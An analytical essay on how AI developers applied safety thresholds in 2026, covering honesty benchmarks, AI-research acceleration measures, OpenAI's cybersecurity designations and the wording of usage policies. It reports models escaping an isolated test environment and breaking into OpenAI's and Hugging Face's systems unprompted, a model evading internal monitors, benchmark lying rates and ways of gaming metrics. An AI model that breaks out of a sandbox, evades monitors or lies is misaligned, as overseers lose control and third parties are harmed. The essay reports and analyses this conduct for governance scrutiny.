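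Anyone who can use the model can easily check the limit on MASK by running the public questions and comparing the result with xAI's. Both models passed in the company's own reports, which gave a rate of 43% for Grok 4 and, that November, 49% for Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode.

A precise limit can still be a poor one. It is hard to see why a model that lies in 49% of these tests should be safe to deploy when one that lies in 51% is not. The test cannot even distinguish the two very well, because with 1,000 questions the standard error at that rate is about 1.6 percentage points. More importantly, a limit of this kind gives the company permission as well as a duty. A score just under xAI's limit passes, whereas a score so close to a verbal threshold would be a reason for concern.

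The benchmark is also only loosely connected to the harm. People might lose control of a model that never lies in a questionnaire, for instance if it openly pursues a badly specified goal. Because the questions are public, a developer can also train on similar ones until the rate falls, without making the model more honest elsewhere.

The limit on restricted queries is harder to check and easier to game, since the result depends on which queries the company includes. Suppose a model answers 8 of 100 dangerous questions and fails with a rate of 8%. If the company adds another 100 questions so blatant that the model refuses them all, the rate falls to 4% and the same model passes. A team might add those questions just to broaden coverage, with no intent to cheat. An outsider would need the full set of questions to notice.

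A per-query rate is also a poor measure of a persistent attacker's chance of success. If each rewording of a question has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

xAI's number differs in kind from OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology thresholds, because it measures how often the finished product refuses. The others ask what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. A system could meet xAI's limit while being extremely capable in biology, and this would matter a great deal if someone stole it or found a reliable way around its filters. A refusal rate is a reasonable test of safeguards, but it cannot show how strong the safeguards need to be.

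### One fifth of the time it took in 2024

OpenAI also uses a number in its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but the number describes the company's own progress. AI reaches the "High" level if its effect, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This level requires tighter security.

A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level in two ways. The leading indicator is that the model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation that takes four weeks, which implies that equivalent progress took about 20 weeks in 2024.

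The framework's 20-week figure depends on which dates one counts. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version in December. It announced o3 later that month and released it in April 2025. The full releases were 19 weeks apart, close to the framework's figure, but the o1 preview came 14 weeks before the o3 announcement and 31 weeks before the o3 release. One fifth of these intervals ranges from about three weeks to six, so a company could cross the threshold or miss it depending on whether it counts announcements or releases.

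It is also unclear what counts as a generation. A developer that releases small updates every few weeks could say that none is a generational improvement, and one that develops a strong model without releasing it has no public date.

The pace must last several months, so one lucky result cannot trigger a halt. But if OpenAI reached the pace and waited 16 weeks to be sure, it would by then have made four generations of progress, which would have taken 80 weeks in 2024. OpenAI says new risks could emerge during such a period faster than its oversight could identify them, yet it would stop only afterward.

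The leading indicator is meant to prevent this, but it is much vaguer. A model might write better code than any employee but be worse at choosing which experiment to run, and reviewers could disagree about whether that is superhuman research. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach "Critical". This helps if someone at the company makes the forecast and others accept it.

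### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

Anthropic set its threshold at a lower rate of acceleration, twice the baseline. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one way to meet it is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In November 2026 Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to this.

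The threshold also applies if the company's models improve as much in one year as they would in two years at the baseline rate. Anthropic must compare the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling.

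The strict baseline narrows this definition, while the words "plausible", "substantial part" and "expect" broaden it. The company does not have to prove that AI caused the whole doubling or wait for the doubling to happen.

The doubling refers to progress in capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that the two can differ widely. If computing power and better algorithms each normally contribute half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so extra labor has diminishing returns. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experiments matter equally, and the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra uses a range of two to three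 for algorithms, which gives four to nine for labor, and raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find.

These figures are rough, as Cotra says. But if they are approximately right, AI would reach a threshold based on doubled productivity long before one based on doubled progress. It would also reach OpenAI's "High" level, which concerns the equivalent of an assistant for each researcher, much earlier than the "Critical" level.

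### A year of estimates just under the line

Anthropic struggled to measure its models against research thresholds well before November. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older threshold for automating entry-level research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all substantially more capable models so that it would not depend on the assessments alone. This resembles its decision on biology, except that here Anthropic responded to doubt with a report.

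METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

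In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research substantially, but estimated the speedup at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below twofold, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, although the true figure might plausibly exceed twofold. METR calculated from the report's numbers that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

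The public statement was technically true, because 1.97 is less than 2, but readers would have learned much more from "about two". A sharp threshold encourages this kind of reporting because the company only has to say whether its result is above or below the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The disagreement was therefore mainly about how much doubt the public report should have conveyed.

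### METR's estimate

METR published the review on November 5 together with a larger study of acceleration at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

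They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

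Anthropic's threshold of 2 lies well inside all of these ranges, so this evidence would not be enough for the company to demonstrate either that it had crossed the threshold or that it had not. As with biology, the result depends on what has to be proved and who has to prove it.

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. On the central estimate, that would mean AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, which would not meet a threshold requiring AI by itself to double it. Anthropic's wording requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the acceleration, and 80% easily meets that requirement. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from the public report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

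The general index may also rise only slightly when a company builds a model mainly to speed up its own research, even though such a model could raise the risk considerably. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* compares two measurements of "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic chose not to release. It was ahead on the index by only about a month of normal progress, but it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

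Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could itself speed it up. But it leaves readers with the benchmark index and METR's word that the redacted evidence supports the conclusion. Outsiders can't fully check the index either, because it includes internal models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so someone who could test only the released models would have found less acceleration.

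### Met by expectation

As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors in its original filing of October 26 that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2 it added that this had happened in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic then announced in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10, that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

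One day earlier, Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The word "expect" matters because without it, Anthropic could have kept reporting that each model fell just short.

Including expectations addresses the weakness in OpenAI's lagging indicator. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will always act late. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic expects to accelerate progress, by how much, or when, and that METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. Anthropic used its forecast to declare a threshold met, which is against its short-term interest,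 so there is less reason to suspect it. But a company could also use a private forecast to argue that a measured doubling was about to fade.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity, use AI to look for suspicious behavior by employees and AI systems, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish its progress subject to outside review. The policy also includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

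A company that doubled its pace would finish a 20-week generation in ten weeks. That would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's, which is four weeks and would require a halt. The lower threshold gives an earlier warning, and because its consequences are milder, Anthropic probably found it easier to admit meeting it.

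## How OpenAI read its cybersecurity thresholds in 2026

OpenAI had to interpret the cybersecurity thresholds in its Preparedness Framework three times in 2026, each time deciding how much its own rules would restrict it. In February it released a coding model that might have reached the "High" level. In July its models broke into another company's systems during a test. In August and September it classified and released its first "Critical" model.

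### The two levels and long-range autonomy

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how far attackers can scale up. It is Critical if it can attack well-defended systems largely by itself. OpenAI describes two routes to each level, joined by "or".

| Level | Either route is enough | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Meet the High security standard; add safeguards against misuse for external deployment; add safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
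| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards for this level |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, and a hardened target is one set up to resist attack. The framework does not define how hardened a target has to be.

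The February dispute was about long-range autonomy, the Research Category for models that can act without human direction for long enough to carry out something like a cyberattack. It appears in three places that matter here:

- In the table of thresholds, the column on risks warns about models that could bypass OpenAI's controls. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, such a model could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, does not mention autonomy.
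- In the table of Research Categories, the "potential response" to long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked category.
- In an appendix, lack of autonomy is one of the claims OpenAI can make to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. The evidence would be tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously.

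### GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past incidents that caused severe harm had all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. OpenAI had a benchmark for each skill, and this was the first model to pass all three.

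The model passed some of the thresholds more convincingly than others. It solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, although an attack counted as solved if the model succeeded once in 16 tries. On the consistency benchmark it scored 90% against 87%, a difference of about three attempts in 102. OpenAI considered good scores on all three benchmarks necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks lacked the active defenses of a hardened target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it added the safeguards against misuse.

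OpenAI did not add the full safeguards against misalignment. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's Senate Bill 53. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that it believed this model lacked the autonomy. OpenAI had already made this point in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and would clarify it in future versions.

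OpenAI's reading has some merit. Safeguards are meant to address risks, and the risk column describes this risk as arising in conjunction with autonomy. A model that cannot work for long without supervision is also unlikely to escape its controls or sabotage research.

But the safeguards column already limits misuse safeguards to external deployment and misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI would most naturally have listed autonomy there too if it had wanted it to be a further condition. The entry in the Research Categories table is weaker evidence, because a "potential response" might apply only once a model has the autonomy in question.

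The appendix is the hardest part to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It treats lack of autonomy as a way to satisfy the requirement, so OpenAI would have to show that the model could not act autonomously. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement applies only if the model can act autonomously, so the company can skip the safeguards as long as it has not found that the model can.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It therefore applied two standards of evidence in the same document. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that capability, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy.

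The two capabilities also overlap, because a model that automates a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target nearly meets the definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI had said it could not rule out that kind of automation. The condition would matter more for a model that was High only because it was good at finding vulnerabilities.

OpenAI may still have been right about this model. Irregular, a security company that tested it, found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI's own network simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis.

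The dispute also concerned the safeguards themselves. OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model by reviewing the activity afterward, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. An earlier criticism of the framework was that only cybersecurity triggers misalignment safeguards. OpenAI interpreted the framework to mean that even High cyber capability does not trigger them by itself.

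The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI had time to fix them. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the company's warning two months before the release.

California's attorney general can enforce the state law, but the office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. As of February, only OpenAI, the company bound by the clause, had publicly ruled on it.

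### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so the company could test their full abilities, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had classified as High, and a more capable unreleased model.

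Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical threshold. Calvin said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that "a plain reading" would put the models at Critical, since they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-days. But Johnston also thought OpenAI might be able to argue otherwise, because the threshold refers to zero-days "of all severity levels" and the incident might not have involved the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

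The first route to Critical is hard to establish from the incident because it requires exploits in many hardened critical systems. The models had broken into two companies' systems, neither of which was obviously critical in the way a power grid is. But a single incident establishes only a minimum for what a model can do, so it cannot show that the model falls below the threshold.

The critics have a stronger case under the second route, which does not mention severity levels or require many targets. The models had the general goal of scoring high on a test, and they found and carried out an attack that nobody had suggested. OpenAI could dispute whether the strategy was "novel" or the targets "hardened". The reduced safeguards would not be a valid objection, because OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do when it does not refuse.

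OpenAI made none of these arguments publicly at the time. When asked whether the models met the Critical standard, a spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been assessed as High. It did not name the unreleased model or explain why the incident had not changed the assessment. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, which implies it never gave the unreleased model that status.

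The incident also made OpenAI's February argument much harder to rely on. Models that operate for days without direction seem to have long-range autonomy, so the clause would require misalignment safeguards on either reading. Johnston asked where those safeguards were. Part of the answer came in August, when OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

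### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

Astra was a different model, which OpenAI said had no part in the Hugging Face incident. The company classified and released Astra within four weeks.

| Date | Classification | What happened to development |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | "Cannot rule out" Critical | OpenAI pauses Astra work that does not meet its new security controls |
| August 18 | May be Critical | It reports a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning; its largest planned run is still on hold, while some Astra training and testing continues |
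| August 28 | No change | It restarts a large reinforcement learning run that it had paused |
| September 1 | Critical | It judges the safeguards sufficient for release; some small experimental runs remain on hold |
| September 3 | Critical | It releases GPT-6 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks.

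OpenAI made the Critical designation on mixed evidence. Its own experts saw Astra compromise a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. Johnston had said the threshold might require this kind of severe exploit, so the result could be a principled reason for treating Astra differently from the July models, though OpenAI did not make that comparison in its announcements. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest.

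OpenAI read "hardened" in the more cautious way, even though it could have cited Irregular's result as a reason to stay below the Critical threshold, since both routes to Critical require hardened targets. Its summary of the threshold was also looser than the definition. The summary described a model that can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This omits the severity levels and is easier to meet than the definition's "without human intervention", although the same announcement gives the full definition further down.

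OpenAI was less strict about what the designation required. The framework requires it to "halt further development", with no exception for work done under better security. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet the new controls and continued the rest. The two-week pause went further, but OpenAI linked it to the Hugging Face incident, and it too covered only certain training.

OpenAI has a reasonable defense. Until September 1, it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. The framework does not clearly require a halt at that stage, although it does require extra safeguards for a model that the company expects to reach Critical. By September 1, OpenAI could say that it had already met the condition for ending a halt by specifying the necessary safeguards.

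If this defense is right, a company that writes its safeguards before it announces the designation never has to halt development, and the company decides when to make the announcement. This might be acceptable if the safeguards are good, because the halt is meant to prevent development without them. But "halt further development" sounds like a much larger commitment than "have your safeguards ready before you declare the model Critical".

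The word "specified" also gives OpenAI a lot of discretion, because it does not require OpenAI to publish anything. OpenAI described many of the measures it took for Astra, including stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring whenever the model used tools, and alignment tests the model had to pass before internal use. But it did not add a general Critical standard to the framework before the release. The framework's appendix lists security practices for High models but not for Critical ones, so it gives outsiders nothing to compare the Astra measures with.

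OpenAI's 2025 framework said the company expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, but OpenAI released Astra under the old text. It published its early guidelines for safety cases on September 28, more than three weeks after the release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

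The framework's test for release is whether OpenAI has "sufficiently" minimized the risk, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether its safeguards for Astra met that test. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to reach the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. However, monitoring was one of the main safeguards, and OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to.

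In both February and August, OpenAI was cautious in judging whether a model might have crossed a threshold, but it interpreted the resulting requirements leniently. The classifications alone therefore make its reading of the framework look stricter than it was.

### How much discretion the framework allows

The 2025 paper *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* argues that the framework would not reliably constrain OpenAI. It uses affordance analysis, a method from the study of technology that examines what a design lets people do, to identify which actions the framework's text demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows. The paper concludes that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks and allows the chief executive to deploy very dangerous systems.

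The framework's text supports the point about the chief executive. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. That person also appoints the group's members, can decide without their participation, and can accept any remaining risk. A board committee can reverse a decision, but the framework does not require it to review each one.

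Still, a guarantee is a demanding test. Almost any policy that leaves someone with a final decision would fail it, and failing it does not show that the company will behave badly. OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development, and its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered. The paper's method shows what the framework permits, but finding out how OpenAI acts within it requires looking at cases like these.

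The best reply to the paper is that a company needs discretion when it learns something its rules did not anticipate. The High safeguards against misalignment apply to large-scale internal deployment, but the July incident happened during an evaluation. A company that followed the text exactly might have closely monitored its employees' coding assistants but not its test environments. OpenAI's new controls covered training and evaluation as well. A complete halt might also have stopped useful safety research on Astra. OpenAI instead gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure environments.

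This is a good argument for letting a company do more than its rules require, and perhaps for letting it depart from them openly when following them would be harmful. It is a much weaker defense of the February decision, because OpenAI had learned nothing new about the clause, had warned months earlier that High models were coming, and interpreted the clause in a way that removed a safeguard.

OpenAI could keep most of this discretion but give up the power to decide what a clause means after seeing the test results. To do that, it would need to publish its interpretation of each clause before testing any model the clause might apply to. For the Critical level, it would need to say which work counts as "development", whether the halt begins when the company cannot rule the level out, and which document must exist before work resumes.

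## How usage policies word their prohibitions

OpenAI could decide what its cybersecurity thresholds meant, but customers have to rely on the text of a usage policy to know what it forbids. These texts vary greatly in length. Anthropic's policy of November 2026 has 88 bulleted prohibitions under 15 headings, not counting its extra requirements for high-risk uses. OpenAI's policy of October 29, 2025 has 30 under four headings, which cover protecting people, respecting privacy, keeping minors safe and empowering people.

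Anthropic's prohibitions have become more detailed over time, while OpenAI's have become more general. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had 34 bulleted prohibitions and a paragraph on child abuse. By June 2024 it had 68 bullets. OpenAI started with detailed rules. In 2021 it published case-by-case requirements and clarified that customers could not build tweet generators. It stopped requiring customers to register their applications in November 2022, merged its use-case and content policies in February 2023, and replaced the remaining product-specific rules with a single set for all its services in October 2025.

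Other developers have mostly written short policies. Google's December 2024 policy has four broad prohibitions and lets the company make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes. In its January 2025 policy, xAI essentially asks users to obey the law, avoid harming people and respect the product's safeguards. Meta's policy for its Llama 3 models is closer to Anthropic's, with lists under each heading, including one that covers guns and illegal weapons. DeepSeek's 2023 model license banned military use, but the company released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT license, which restricts no uses.

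### Seven uses under three texts

The table below applies the literal wording of three policies to seven requests. A human reviewer might well be more lenient.

| Use | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed gun shop wants an advertisement for a pistol | Forbids it | Permits it | Unclear |
| An engineer designs a drone that rams other drones | Unclear | Forbids it | Forbids it |
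| A volunteer writes a truthful leaflet for a candidate | Forbids it | Permits it | Forbids it |
| A campaign writes each voter a truthful letter based on a personal profile | Forbids it | Depends on the source of the data | Forbids it |
| A police analyst uses phone records to find a missing person | Permits it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| An app scores its users' trustworthiness and tells them so | Forbids it | Probably permits it | Forbids it |
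| A company writes software for running fake accounts | Unclear | Forbids it | Probably forbids it |

Anthropic's policy is longer than OpenAI's but permits more of these uses. Much of the extra length comes from conditions that narrow a prohibition, such as "illegally" or "without authorization".

### Weapons

Anthropic's 2023 policy prohibited customers from designing, marketing, helping distribute or using weapons, explosives or other systems designed to hurt or kill people. The June 2024 version dropped "utilize" and added producing and modifying, but still covered marketing. A gun shop therefore could not ask Claude to write advertisements, even if everything it sold was legal. The current policy forbids acquiring, selling or transferring weapons only when this is illegal or gets around controls such as licensing, so the shop can now use Claude for its advertisements.

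The rules on making weapons became broader. The older wording did not make clear whether "designed to cause harm" to people described every item on the list or only the "other systems" at the end. The maker of a drone that rams other drones could have argued that its product was not designed to hurt anyone. The current policy covers systems that deliver "lethal or destructive force", which removes that argument. It also lists targeting and fire-control software, which someone might otherwise describe as ordinary programming.

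The clause on "high-yield explosives" in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) has also given way to one that covers explosive devices of any size.

One new item is probably too broad. It forbids modifying biological agents to "adjust or optimize" their lethality, transmissibility or virulence, but vaccine researchers adjust virulence when they weaken a virus to make a live vaccine. The section's heading is about weapons, which suggests that vaccine work is allowed. However, the section has no exception for medical research, although the section on hacking has one for security research.

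OpenAI's only line on weapons bans "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (the E stands for explosives). This covers the drone engineer without needing a list of weapons. It also covers a hunter who asks which shotgun to buy, because buying a shotgun is procurement. OpenAI presumably does not close hunters' accounts, but the clause makes no exception for them.

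### Elections

Anthropic's 2023 ban on political campaigning applied only to businesses. In 2024 the company extended it to everyone and forbade users to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". A student who asked for help with a persuasive essay in favor of a carbon tax would have broken this rule.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained why the company then narrowed the ban. It had considered a blanket ban appropriate while the effects of AI-generated content on democracy were unknown, but users said the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 the policy allowed honest advocacy and prohibited deception, disruption of elections and "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed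 at gaming AI answers* that the prohibition on personalized targeting has since been removed.

Suppose a campaign asks Claude to write each of 50,000 voters on file a truthful letter about the issue they care about most. All the earlier policies prohibited this, at least for a campaign organization. The current elections section does not, but the surveillance section might. It forbids targeting people without their consent by monitoring their online activities or associations, including through previously collected data. The letters are probably still forbidden if the campaign inferred each voter's interests from browsing records, but they are allowed if the voters answered a survey and agreed to this use. Anthropic therefore loosened the rule less than the deletion suggests.

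There is a reasonable argument for dropping the ban. Campaigns have always sent different leaflets to different households, and tailoring a truthful letter to its reader does not make it deceptive. But a model makes it easy to promise different things to thousands of people, and journalists would struggle to notice contradictions among letters that only their recipients see. The current usage policy covers false statements about policies, but two vague promises can conflict without either being clearly false.

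*Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026) says the same revision tightened election policy ahead of the midterms. This is partly right, because the new text also spells out bans on faking messages from election authorities and news outlets. But it took effect nine days after the vote, so the older rule on targeting formally applied throughout the campaign.

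The wording of a prohibition also affects how much misuse a company reports. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. It found that about 0.51% concerned elections or voting. About 0.002% broke the company's election rules, which is about five conversations if that share applies to the whole sample. Under the 2024 policy, every request for help with a campaign speech would have counted as a violation, so the same conversations would have produced a higher figure.

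OpenAI's policy is still close to Anthropic's 2024 position. It lists political campaigning and lobbying in the same item as election interference. The item follows a sentence about manipulating and deceiving people, so a user could argue that it covers only dishonest campaigning. However, OpenAI introduces the list with "including any use for", which suggests that it means to cover all campaigning.

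### Surveillance

In 2024 Anthropic forbade all official law enforcement uses except back-office work and the analysis of data to find missing people. The current policy instead lets police use Claude unless the purpose is on a list of forbidden ones, such as suggesting whom to investigate, arrest or prosecute. It clearly allows a police press office to have a road safety leaflet translated, which was unclear under the 2024 policy because the back-office exception listed training, call centers, document summaries and accounting but not translation.

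The treatment of searches for missing people changed in the opposite direction. The current policy forbids tracking people's location without their consent, even through data that someone has already collected. Its exceptions include journalism, security research and legal research, but not searches for missing people, who cannot consent. I think the wording does forbid these searches, but Anthropic very probably doesn't want it to.

 

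When the company rewrote its law enforcement language in 2025, it said the rewrite did not change what was allowed. A police analyst who has only the current text cannot tell whether the old permission still applies.

Anthropic broadened its surveillance clause after complaints that it was already too strict. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* relayed a report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the 2025 version, which covered tracking a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication". The current version adds movements, biometrics, online activities and associations, and forbids building tools for such surveillance.

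Other items in the same section became narrower. In 2024 Anthropic completely banned scoring people's trustworthiness. It now bans this only "without notification or their consent". The wording could mean that either notification or consent is enough, or that a company needs both. A company that wants to score its users could choose the first reading and add a notice to its terms of service. OpenAI's ban on social scoring has no such condition.

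OpenAI's policy has a similar weakness in its ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". A vendor could add one other input, such as the number of past arrests, and argue that the prediction no longer rests solely on traits. Deleting "solely" would close this gap, but might also stop a psychiatrist from assessing a patient's risk of violence.

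### Deceptive campaigns

Anthropic's 2023 usage policy contained a short ban on "coordinated inauthentic behavior or disinformation campaigns". The first term refers to groups of accounts that hide who runs them. The 2024 policy dropped the phrase and split the subject across several sections, putting fake personas under misinformation, fake reviews under fraud, and posing as a human under privacy.

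Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* says the company had seen state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The policy already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered, so Anthropic put them in one section that covers both political and commercial deception.

The new section collects old rules and extends them. The 2024 items mostly concerned false content and false identities, so a programmer who wrote software for managing fake accounts but none of the posts could claim to have broken none of them. The current policy prohibits building, maintaining and selling such tools. It also forbids seeding the web with sites that pose as independent sources so that search engines and AI systems repeat their claims. This applies even if every claim is true, because the deception is about who is making them.

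The prohibition is broad enough to cover people with good reasons to hide their identity. For example, a dissident who criticizes a government under an invented name operates a fake persona and misleads readers about the origin of the criticism. The section has no exception for people at risk, and it does not distinguish a pseudonym from a sockpuppet, a false account used to simulate support, though a reviewer could reasonably do so.

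The consolidation is also incomplete, because the disinformation section still has its own rule on fake personas, with an exception for clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. The new section has no such exception, although it requires an aim to mislead, which an obvious parody lacks.

A much smaller change in the disinformation section may affect more people. The 2024 policy forbade users to "create and disseminate" misleading information, while the current one says "create or disseminate". The rule now covers a teacher who writes a false news story for a lesson on spotting false news, even if the teacher never publishes it.

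The same revision relaxed the rules for honest automated publishing. Anthropic previously classed automatically generated content for external publication as a high-risk use and required human review and disclosure. Rijo notes that this category is no longer on the high-risk list. A publisher can now run an automated news site under its own name with fewer obligations, but may not run several sites falsely presented as independent of each other.

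### Lists that begin with "this includes"

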